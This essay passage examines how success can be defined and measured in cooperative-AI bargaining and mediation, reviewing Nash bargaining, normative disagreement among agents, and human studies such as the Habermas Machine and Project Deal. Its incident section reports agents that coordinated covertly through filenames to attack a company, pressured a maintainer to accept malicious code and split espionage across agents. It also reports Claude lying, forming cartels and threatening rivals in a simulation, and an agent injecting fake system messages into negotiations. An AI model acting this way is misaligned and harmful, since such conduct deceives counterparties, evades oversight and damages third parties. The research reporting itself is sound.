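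An open social study probably would not have exposed a comparable error. Suppose researchers spent a year in Nova Scotia with an AI mediator, and the fishers ended the year with an agreement about seasons. The equivalent of a blind agent would be a mediator that made the same proposals at the same meetings whatever anyone told it. The parties might have reached an agreement with that mediator too, because a court ruling had changed their prospects or they were tired of fighting. The researchers couldn't repeat the year to find out. They could try both mediators in many smaller disputes, but they would need disputes similar enough to compare and some agreement on what counts as success.

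But they would probably notice some problems sooner, because people, unlike soldiers in StarCraft, can complain about being ignored. A fisher whose objections never changed a proposal might well say so at the second meeting. That would be good evidence that the mediator wasn't taking objections into account, but it wouldn't show whether doing so would have changed the agreement.

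## Can success be defined when interests conflict?

A researcher comparing two AI mediators in the lobster dispute would have to decide which agreements count as success. Dafoe and colleagues called the task of improving joint welfare "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. A good test of this claim is an example in which everyone knows all the relevant facts, because any remaining ambiguity can't be due to missing information.

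Suppose two parties can choose agreement A, B or C. A is worth 10 to the first party and 2 to the second, B is worth 6 and 5, and C is worth 5.2 to each. If they don't agree, both get 0. These numbers are utilities, which represent what each party prefers and how strongly.

All three agreements are Pareto improvements on having no agreement, because someone gains and nobody loses. But switching from any one of them to another hurts one of the parties, so all three are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no further Pareto improvement is possible.

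Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation as reaching a Pareto improvement that the parties could have missed. To that extent the problem is well defined, since any of the three agreements is better than none. But they also want some researchers to take the perspective of a social planner, who tries to achieve "some notion of social welfare" for a whole population. They don't specify which notion, and a planner would need one to choose between A, B and C.

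### Three standards and a change of units

Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the two parties' utilities under an agreement, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what they get without one. The pair (*d*₁, *d*₂) is called the disagreement point, and here it is (0, 0). Three common standards are:

- The utilitarian standard picks the agreement with the largest sum, *u*₁ + *u*₂.
- The egalitarian standard picks the Pareto-efficient agreement with the largest minimum gain, min(*u*₁ − *d*₁, *u*₂ − *d*₂).
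- The Nash bargaining standard, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The top half of the table applies them to the example, and the bottom half does the same with all the second party's utilities multiplied by five.

| Agreement | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
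| A | 10, 2 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 6, 5 | 11 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 5.2, 5.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 27.04 |
| A, rescaled | 10, 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| B, rescaled | 6, 25 | 31 | 6 | 150 |
| C, rescaled | 5.2, 26 | 31.2 | 5.2 | 135.2 |

Before the rescaling, A has the largest sum, C the largest minimum and B the largest product. Afterwards, C has the largest sum and A the largest minimum, while B still has the largest product.

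The rescaling doesn't change the second party's preferences. It still likes C best and A least, and it would still accept the same gambles between them. Utility has no natural unit, so adding two people's utilities is like adding one person's height in feet to another's in inches. Before the sum or the minimum can mean anything, someone has to judge how much a unit of the first party's utility matters compared with a unit of the second's. The parties' choices can't settle this, because both halves of the table describe those choices equally well.

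Researchers who add up rewards in a game are comparing people, whether or not they mean to. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes an unequal prisoner's dilemma in which raw rewards can make a defector look more cooperative than the player it exploits. The paper proposes putting rewards on a common scale by locating each agent's reward within that agent's own range before comparing agents.

A simple way to do something similar here is to divide each party's utilities by the best it could get, which is 10 for the first party and 5.2 for the second. B then wins on all three standards. But this assumes that the best available outcome matters equally to both parties, which might be false if one is choosing a holiday and the other is trying to feed a household. The scale also depends on which options are available. Suppose there is a fourth agreement worth 0 to the first party and 20 to the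 second. Dividing the second party's utilities by 20 instead of 5.2 gives A the highest sum again and C the highest minimum, even though the new agreement doesn't win on any standard.

### Why a stable answer may be unfair

B has the highest Nash product in both halves of the table because multiplying one party's utilities by five multiplies every product by five. This is convenient for benchmark builders, who don't have to compare welfare between people. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) calls the Nash solution a "precise normative benchmark" for AI negotiators and warns that models trained on records of human negotiations reproduce the power asymmetries in those records.

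But the Nash product can reproduce power asymmetries too. Suppose the first party has another offer worth 5 to it, so the disagreement point is (5, 0). The products are now 5 × 2 = 10 for A, 1 × 5 = 5 for B and 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04 for C. A now has the highest product, so the second party's payoff drops from 5 to 2 because the first party has another offer. A may be a good prediction of what two tough negotiators would agree to, but that is a poor reason to call it fair.

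Improving an option can also hurt someone. If A becomes worth 16 to the first party instead of 10 and nothing else changes, A's product rises to 32 and beats B's. The second party again drops from 5 to 2, although no agreement has become worse for anyone. Another standard, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, is based on each party's gain as a share of the most it could gain. Changing the units doesn't affect the result under this standard either, but adding or removing an option that nobody picks can. So even people who refuse to compare welfare still have to choose a standard. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls this "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", meaning that people can't avoid the choice by building a better learning program.

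Another defence of the Nash solution is that bargaining itself leads to it. If two rational parties take turns making offers and delay barely reduces the value of a deal, they end up close to the Nash solution. When delay reduces the value more, the split depends on the details of the procedure. Suppose the parties are dividing a pie, and each round of delay multiplies its value by δ. If the proposer's share is σ, the other party could wait one round, become the proposer and get δσ. The proposer therefore offers that amount, so 1 − σ = δσ and σ = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 53 percent, and with δ = 0.5 it gets 67 percent. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, no amount of training removes the advantage of moving first.

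People seem to like compromises that maximize the Nash product. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the best compromise among proposals that would affect three equal groups. In one example, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger Nash product. In scenarios where different proposals had the largest sum and the largest product, 116 of 216 responses were for the Nash option and 37 were for the one with the largest sum. When participants also saw charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 responses were for the Nash option.

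This is good evidence against treating the sum as the obvious default. It is weaker evidence for the Nash product's main technical advantage, because every scenario measured all the groups in the same unit, such as dollars or days of waiting. Participants could therefore compare a dollar for one group with a dollar for another, and the Nash product is supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

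### When fair agents fail to agree

A planner can at least choose one standard and stick to it. If each party sends its own agent, the agents may have learned different standards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) showed that such agents can fail to cooperate even though each seeks an outcome that is fair by some reasonable standard. The researchers call this problem normative disagreement.

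Their simplest example resembles the game about meeting at the north or south end of a lake. If both players choose the first option, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and otherwise they get nothing. The first option has the larger sum and the second has the larger minimum. If they pick between the two options by tossing a coin that both can see, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of their payoffs is largest.

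In the lake game, the payoffs were 2 and 1 at one end and 1 and 2 at the other. Tossing a coin to choose the end gives each player 1.5 on average, and it is the right choice under every standard that treats the players alike. Reasonable standards conflict only when the game is lopsided, and even then they rule out some outcomes. If two players can have either (15, 10) or (1, 11), the second player can't defend (1, 11) as fair, because it has a smaller sum and a smaller minimum, and is more unequal.

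Stastny and colleagues also built a more complicated game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect one kind of coin only by reaching it together. Always doing so gives the largest total reward, but one agent benefits more than the other. An agent can collect another kind of coin alone, if the coin is its own colour. If the agents care about equality, the better-off one should therefore let the other take some of these coins without retaliating.

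The researchers trained agents for these games with a form of tit-for-tat:

1. They chose a standard of welfare. It was either the sum of rewards or the sum minus a penalty for inequality.
2. They trained a pair of agents to do as well as possible by that standard.
3. They trained a separate punishment strategy, which makes the other player's reward as low as possible.
4. During play, each agent compared the other's actions with what its own standard recommended. If it detected a defection, it switched to punishment for a while.

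They then paired agents from separate training runs. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed, and 1 was the best possible result by one of the two standards. In the coin game, pairs scored 0.82 if both agents used the sum and 0.95 if both penalized inequality. Pairs with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which standard. The likely reason is that in one arrangement the worse-off agent takes coins that the other considers forbidden, while in the reverse the worse-off agent asks for less than the other would allow. Some agents in this game mistook a different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

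Separate training alone doesn't explain these failures. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simpler coin game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. Another training method has agents anticipate how their actions affect each other's learning, without any explicit standard of fairness. Its agents always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the lopsided meeting game, agents from different runs settled on different outcomes and often failed when paired. Cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that an agent can bargain.

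Stastny and colleagues partly fixed the problem by giving agents a list of acceptable standards. An agent that notices its partner is merely following a different standard picks again from its own list instead of punishing. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the agent that had insisted on the sum could also accept the inequality penalty, and to 0.69 when only its partner was flexible.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If one agent accepts either standard and the other accepts only the one that suits it, they end up with the stubborn agent's choice. Each developer therefore has some reason to build a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents with different standards fail to agree. The researchers also proved a version of this trade-off, in which a strategy that does well enough against partners with other standards is no longer in equilibrium, so some opponent can take advantage of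 it.

### Negotiating in words

These agents couldn't explain themselves, so language might help. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents debate how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing time among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical framework. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over people with greater medical need. After three rounds, the final allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone, and the first agent partly moderated the other's bias.

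This suggests that a clash of standards needn't end in failure. However, the agents had no clients who stood to gain or lose and no way to punish each other, so their problem was easier than the one Stastny and colleagues studied.

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents bargain over limited road space, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers. The agents agreed in 750 of 1,080 negotiations. They generally agreed more often when at least one was told to consider both groups' needs than when both were trying to get as much road as possible. They agreed less often when the two groups were the same size, even though an equal split would seem the obvious compromise. Both agents ran on the same small model, so the study leaves open how agents from different companies would do. It also didn't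 separate disagreements about fairness from stubbornness.

The designers also had to decide what would happen if the groups didn't agree. They gave each group road space in proportion to its density and reduced the value of that space by 10 percent for each round after the first, to reflect the delay. After five rounds, each group's share was worth 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of its initial value. This rule is reasonable, but someone who thinks that human drivers have a prior claim to the road might reject it.

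### What the formulas take as given

All the standards start with a list of parties, a list of options and each party's preferences. A game's designers supply these, but people in a social dispute may disagree about all of them.

Adding a party can change which agreements count as improvements. Suppose B would reduce the utility of someone outside the negotiation by 3 units. B is a Pareto improvement if only the two negotiators count, but not if everyone does. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperation within a group can harm people outside it, and give the example of sellers who agree to keep prices high. They claim that the problem is well defined if the set of agents is given, but in Nova Scotia one of the main disputes is over who has the right to take part.

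The disagreement point can be just as contentious. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that designers must specify it but usually leave it implicit. If talks about the lobster fishery fail, the commercial fishers might say that the official season still applies to everyone, and the Sipekne'katik First Nation that its treaty right still stands. Each side would then calculate its gains from a different starting point, and each could see a shorter Indigenous season as its own concession.

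The formulas also require that preferences exist before the parties meet and can be discovered. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people may be unable to express their preferences fully, and may have reasons to misrepresent them. In the original example, a party can gain by lying under each standard. If the planner uses the sum, the second party can get C, its favourite, by reporting five times its true utility for every option. If the planner uses the minimum, the first party can get A by reporting a fifth of its true utility for every option. Scaling utilities this way doesn't change the choice under the Nash product, but the first party can still get A by inventing an outside offer worth more than 3⅓.

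Even honest people may change their minds during a negotiation, perhaps because they learn why something matters to the other side. Dafoe and colleagues set this aside by defining the field as one that takes agents' fundamental preferences as given. That is a sensible limit for a research programme, but it leaves out part of the problem in disputes where part of the work is helping people decide what they want.

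Some researchers think preferences are the wrong place to start. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with norms that the people affected could agree to. It argues that people will agree much more easily on norms, such as compensating those they harm, than on a formula for comparing everyone's preferences. If they can't agree and the system hardly affects anyone else, they lose only the benefits of cooperating. Disagreement is more dangerous when the system seriously harms others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly predicts that AI negotiators will often fail if they can reason only about individual preferences, and suggests that they could make commitments based on shared values. This approach doesn't remove the incentive to lie, however, and the paper asks how anyone would detect an agent that falsely claimed to have principles.

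### Reporting more than one standard

A defender of benchmarks can accept much of this and reply that researchers don't have to choose a single standard. They can report the sum, the minimum and the product, and readers can use whichever they prefer. GovSim already reports survival, total catch and equality separately.

Reporting separate measures works well for describing results. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports agreement, efficiency and fairness separately for language models that negotiate as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. A Claude model reached an efficient agreement most often, in 21.2 percent of tasks, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-5.4. But many of Claude's agreements were lopsided, and the two models reached agreements that were both efficient and fair almost equally often (8.5 and 8.1 percent). A single score would have hidden this. The fairness threshold is still a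 choice, however. It required the product of the two shares to be at least 0.20, which a 72–28 split of the full surplus would satisfy.

The standards may also agree in most cases. Moore and colleagues applied the sum and the Nash product to three existing datasets of moral and social judgements, and found that they led to different choices in less than 2 percent of cases, compared with about 17 percent of scenarios with randomly generated numbers. The datasets weren't records of disputes, though, and serious disputes are more likely when no option looks best to everyone.

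Several scores are less useful when someone has to act on them. A training program usually needs one reward, a contest needs one winner, and the parties in the example can sign only one agreement. Stastny and colleagues dealt with this by giving each pair of agents its highest score under any of the standards. That was reasonable for finding out whether agents failed to cooperate at all, but it would be too lenient as a general measure of success. If the standards were the sum and the minimum, A and C would both get full marks and B would get 0.96, so an agent that always insisted on A for its client would get a perfect score whenever it succeeded.

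Another option is to give credit only for agreements that leave everyone better off than before, and to credit all such agreements equally. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, includes situations where this would make sense. In one, two players want the same neutral province, and giving it to either can be part of an efficient equilibrium. Players who are good at cooperating should be able to settle on one of the two, and researchers can observe whether they do without deciding who deserves the province.

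This is probably the best simple measure of whether agents waste opportunities. But it can't distinguish a good negotiator from one that accepts the first offer better than nothing. An agent that always took the 2 in agreement A would get full credit, even if its client was unhappy with the result. The measure also gives no credit for changes that benefit many people at someone's expense, such as transferring fishing quota from one group to another. Dafoe and colleagues mention a weaker test, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which allows such changes if the winners could compensate the losers. But the winners don't actually have to compensate them, so the losers may not regard the result as cooperation.

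Both versions of the reply also rely on the designers' list of parties and choice of disagreement point. If those are wrong, every score in the report can be wrong in the same direction. Concordia's designers avoided adding up welfare by labelling strategies as cooperative in advance, but they still had to decide whose view of cooperation counts.

### Uncertain goals and disputed goals

People can lack an agreed goal because they don't know what they want or because they want different things. In the first case, a family might want a good holiday but not know what that would be. They can look at pictures, remember earlier trips or try a weekend somewhere. An AI system can help with this kind of uncertainty by asking questions or learning from people's choices.

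Researchers can also test such a system fairly cleanly by giving a simulated person a hidden preference and checking whether the agent discovers it. In OvercookedV2, a cook who can't see the recipe faces a simple version of this problem, which has a correct answer.

Parties can disagree even when they all have full information. The tit-for-tat agents that Stastny and colleagues trained knew each other's rewards exactly, yet some pairs scored only 0.12. In the example with three agreements, both parties can know every number in the table and still argue about which agreement is fair. More data about the options wouldn't help, but talking, compromising or accepting a fair procedure might.

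Most real disputes contain both problems. The dispute over lobster fishing in Nova Scotia is partly about whether fishing outside the commercial season harms stocks, and better surveys could reduce that uncertainty. If the surveys found no harm, some commercial fishers might drop their objections, but others might still think everyone should follow the same season, and surveys can't show whether they are right. More information can also reveal a disagreement nobody had noticed, as when the family learns that the grandparents hate the beach.

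Even the factual part requires some agreement about whose facts to use. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a proposed bargain can fail because the parties use different standards of fairness or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Negotiating over the estimates creates a second bargaining problem, and possibly a third about how to settle the second. Clifton suggests that the parties could defer to a third party they both trust, but they would first have to agree on one. The federal government tried something like this when it appointed Surette, but most of Nova Scotia's First Nations declined to meet him.

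A benchmark designer can test how an agent handles an uncertain goal by knowing the goal and hiding it from the agent. When the parties dispute the goal, the designer can still record what each party gained, whether they reached an agreement and how agents with different standards treated one another. But to combine those records into a single score, the designer has to adopt a standard that some parties may have good reasons to reject.

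## Can research in open social settings be rigorous?

Researchers who don't want to choose a standard for people in a dispute can ask those people whether they endorse an agreement, or have them vote on a rule. But the researchers still have to find out whether their AI system caused the result and whether it would happen again with other people. If studies in social settings can't establish either, the case for moving research there is weak, however important the disputes are.

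Several teams have tried to study open social settings rigorously. Each team held constant some of the things that people in Nova Scotia are arguing about, and what they learned depends a lot on which things they held constant.

### The Habermas Machine

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named an AI mediator after him and tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. A round took about 15 minutes and worked as follows:

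1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used a simulated election to pick the best drafts.
3. The participants ranked these drafts, and the winner went back to the group.
4. Each person privately criticized the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, which the group also ranked.
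5. Each person chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Participants could hold any view and give any reason for it, and nobody gave the system a correct answer about the voting age. But Tessler and colleagues chose the questions, formed the groups and set the objective of producing a statement the group would endorse. Endorsing a statement also didn't put anyone's livelihood at risk.

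To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average against 105), and longer statements got better ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no fairer as summaries of what the group thought.

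This is good evidence that the system could write a better group statement than a briefly trained amateur. It doesn't show much about how the system compares with professional mediators, who might also have made good use of the criticism stage that this comparison left out.

A smaller experiment by Tessler and colleagues is more impressive methodologically. People had preferred the revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time, but they might just have liked whatever they had spent more effort on. So in 50 further groups, everyone wrote criticisms, and the researchers compared revised statements from a system that had read the criticisms with statements from one that hadn't. People ranked the statements from the system that had read them higher. The researchers had changed only whether the system read the criticisms, as they could have done in a clean environment, even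 though participants were free to write what they liked.

They also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index is the difference between the percentages on each side of a question, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The index rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority. In a separate set of 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and the index didn't change. But those people couldn't talk to each other either, so the comparison doesn't show whether five people talking in a room would have done just as well as the system.

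Finally, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly in spring 2023 with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding. Groups again became less divided. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

Most of the criticism concerns the system's objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several objections, including Volpe's point that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the target and the method of combining rankings all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated some of this, noting that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Their follow-up essay,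 *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), suggests that such a system could also set out what a group agrees on and what it still has to discuss. That might be more useful in Nova Scotia than a statement everyone can sign, but researchers would need another way to score it.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned what the endorsements mean in a letter to *Science*, summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They argued that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, and that this impression may rest on a misunderstanding of how it works. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that a person wrote the statements. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes that the system doesn't inform anyone. If everyone in a group is wrong about lobster stocks, they can all endorse a false statement.

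### Voting on a rule for sharing money

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people decide by voting what was fair. In their game, four players received coins each round and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among the players. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who puts in a coin gets back only 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 of a coin, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

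The researchers compared three familiar rules. Suppose one player has 10 coins and the others have 2 each. The rich player puts in 5, and the others put in everything they have. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets back | Each other player gets back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
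| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players for their effort, but the rich player loses half of what they put in. In the most unequal games, rich players stopped contributing under this rule, which left less for everyone.

Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule. They trained models to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. This rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

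Then 2,508 people tested the learned rule. Each group played ten rounds under it and ten under one of the familiar rules, with the order balanced across groups, and then voted on which to play again for more money. A rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically. The learned rule won 66 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 63 percent of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

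This careful experiment shows that a program can find a rule that people prefer to each of the obvious alternatives after trying both. The researchers let the players judge what was fair, but they fixed who could vote, how fast the fund grew and how many coins each player started with. They also chose a standard themselves when they treated the majority's choice as the right one, which is no more neutral than adding up everyone's coins.

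Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majorities may mistreat minorities. Their game offered some protection against this, because the rich player could stop contributing. When they trained another rule with simulated players who cared only about their own returns, it paid mainly the three poorer players. Under that rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone did worse, so most people preferred the original. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection. In a vote among everyone who fishes for lobster in Nova Scotia, the commercial fishers would probably outnumber the Sipekne'katik First Nation, whose claim rests on a treaty and not on how many people support it.

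### A contest among negotiators

An experiment can involve many people without the outcome affecting anyone. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. The 451 agents conducted 180,098 negotiations with one another over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair or table. *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, published the study in 2026.

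Contestants were largely free to decide how their agents behaved, but the organizers fixed the parties, the issues and the payoffs, and nobody was really looking for a flat. The contest was therefore closer to Concordia than to a study of a social dispute, though its measures are useful for both.

Vaccaro and colleagues distinguished between claiming value and creating it. Suppose a seller will accept $60 for a chair and a buyer will pay up to $100. Any sale between those prices creates $40 of value, and a price of $90 lets the seller claim $30 of it. When people negotiate over several issues, the total can vary too. Suppose a landlord assigns 60 points to getting the rent they want and 40 to the moving date, and the tenant assigns 40 to the rent and 60 to the date. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 50 points. If the landlord gets the rent and the tenant gets the date, each gets 60,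 which creates 20 more points in total.

The researchers also measured the impression an agent left on the other side, which negotiation scholars call subjective value. It matters because people who feel badly treated may not want to deal with each other again. But AI agents produced these ratings, and Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.576 between them and ratings by people. They call this strong and take it as a sign that their findings extend to negotiations with people. But the AI ratings account for only about a third of the variation in the human ones. That may be enough to compare averages over thousands of negotiations, provided the errors don't favour one style of negotiating, but it isn't enough to tell whether a particular person would be satisfied.

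The main finding was that agents instructed to be warm did better overall. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to use ruthless tactics, and other agents kept walking away from it. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more value. Warmth helped by preventing breakdowns, so its advantage should depend on how much a client loses when talks fail. A client with a good alternative offer might prefer a colder agent.

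Warmth may not have caused even this. The contestants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The large number of negotiations doesn't help much, because each agent used the same instructions in hundreds of them. For a question about how to write instructions, the sample is closer to 451 than to 180,098. The researchers could get stronger evidence by adding a request for warmth to a random half of the contestants' instructions.

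The contest was better at showing the limits of a single score. One agent tricked its opponents into revealing the offers they would accept by sending them fake system messages, which few human negotiators would fall for. It was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left, which hurt its overall ranking.

### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold things for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then haggled on an office messaging system for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Only one was real, and participants didn't find out which until they had answered a survey about all four.

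*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a different kind of agent market that Microsoft had built a few months earlier. The two markets are easy to confuse because both have AI agents on each side of a sale.

| | Project Deal, real market | Project Deal, three study markets | Magentic Marketplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People represented | 69 employees | The same 69 employees | None; customers and businesses are simulated |
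| Goods | Belongings that changed hands | Belongings that didn't change hands | Simulated |
| Payment | Added to or taken from a $100 gift card | None | Simulated |
| Models compared | No, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, in two of the three | Yes |

In the real market, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the study markets, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with equal odds. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Because the assignment was random, this is fairly good evidence that the better model caused the better results. However, the agents chose their own trades, so the price gap may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities.

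People with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals just as fair as people with Opus did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did. Anthropic rightly reports that this difference isn't statistically significant, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real one. If 61 percent of people prefer the better model's results, a study would need about 170 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference.

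These participants were colleagues with $100 to spend, and many wanted their agents to be nice. But they also had real preferences that nobody had written down in advance, which exposed some of the agents' mistakes. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. An evaluation based on prices would have counted that as a normal purchase, or even a bargain.

Magentic Marketplace specifies what every customer wants, so researchers can calculate the best possible total welfare and measure how close the agents come. The best models came close only when the search system worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. Microsoft has released the code and data, so anyone can rerun the experiment. The two projects complement each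 other, since a researcher could look for first-proposal bias in a market like Anthropic's, or make the preferences of Magentic's simulated customers vaguer, like those people state in a ten-minute interview.

### What incidents reveal

Some evidence comes from agents doing things that nobody planned to study. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, examined three such cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026:

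- During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. They coordinated through a hidden message board, which they had made out of filenames in a compromised internal system.
- In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 put pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Separate runs of the model used public code repositories to coordinate.
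- A hacking group used Claude for espionage by breaking the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to different agents.

Only the last of these came from ordinary use. The others began as tests and went on to affect the real world. But all three revealed something that tests of single agents had missed. The hackers' subtasks looked harmless one at a time, so checking each agent separately didn't reveal the plan. The message board gave OpenAI's agents useful exploits and also a justification, since some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. A benchmark designer listing the ways agents can communicate would probably not have included filenames. According to Anderson, the documents that companies publish about new models still contain almost no tests of several agents together.

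It is much harder to say why these things happened. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they might have attacked Hugging Face without encouragement from their peers. To find out how much the peers mattered, researchers would have to randomize which agents could access the board. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse. Outsiders don't know how much safety training those models had received. Incident reports also don't show how often similar groups of agents behaved well, because people write them only when something goes wrong.

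Companies can sometimes establish more by turning an observation into an experiment. Claude had lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic suspected that this behaviour came from two kinds of training, one for running a business and one for resisting hostile agents. When it left both out for a later model, the behaviour disappeared. This is good evidence that at least one of them was responsible, but we can't tell which because Anthropic removed them together. Anthropic could run this experiment only because it controlled the training and could repeat the competition.

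Incidents are therefore a good source of things to test, but they are likely to be less useful when the damage is gradual. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* points out that some incidents with many agents are diffuse, with no single obvious point of failure. For example, if AI negotiators slowly drove up the price of lobster licences, there might never be a specific incident to report.

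### What studies with people cost

Koster and colleagues needed about eight months to recruit their participants. The three main experiments involved 4,776 people, and the researchers used roughly 4,000 further records to train the system. Payments for the main experiments came to no more than about £38,000, at a maximum of £8 per person, so money may not have been the main difficulty. Four strangers had to be online together, and each round lasted until the slowest player finished. If a player ran out of time twice, a program that responded at random replaced them, and the researchers discarded the incomplete game.

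Better AI won't remove most of this effort. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can summarize thousands of opinions quickly, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Online studies are at least cheaper than in-person ones. Social scientists relied on them much more during the pandemic, and others then questioned whether the results held outside it (Peyton, Huber and Coppock, 2022).

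Ethics review takes time too, and it affects what researchers can study. A committee of outside academics approved the redistribution game, which put small sums at stake. Tessler and colleagues screened their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments. That was sensible, but it makes their results less informative about disputes in which people already insult each other.

Some researchers have tried to get more realistic behaviour by not asking for consent. In 2025, Reddit threatened legal action after it emerged that a team had secretly used AI bots to try to persuade people on the site. Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment* summarizes both sides. Defenders said that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, while critics said that the deception could destroy trust in a forum where people debate in earnest.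 The defenders may be right about behaviour, but a mediator who experimented secretly on the fishers in Nova Scotia would wrong them and could make the dispute worse.

Models also change faster than researchers publish studies. The Habermas Machine used a version of Chinchilla, an older language model, and its citizens' assembly took place about a year and a half before publication. Anthropic published Project Deal less than five months after the trading, and was already calling Opus 4.5 its "then-frontier" model.

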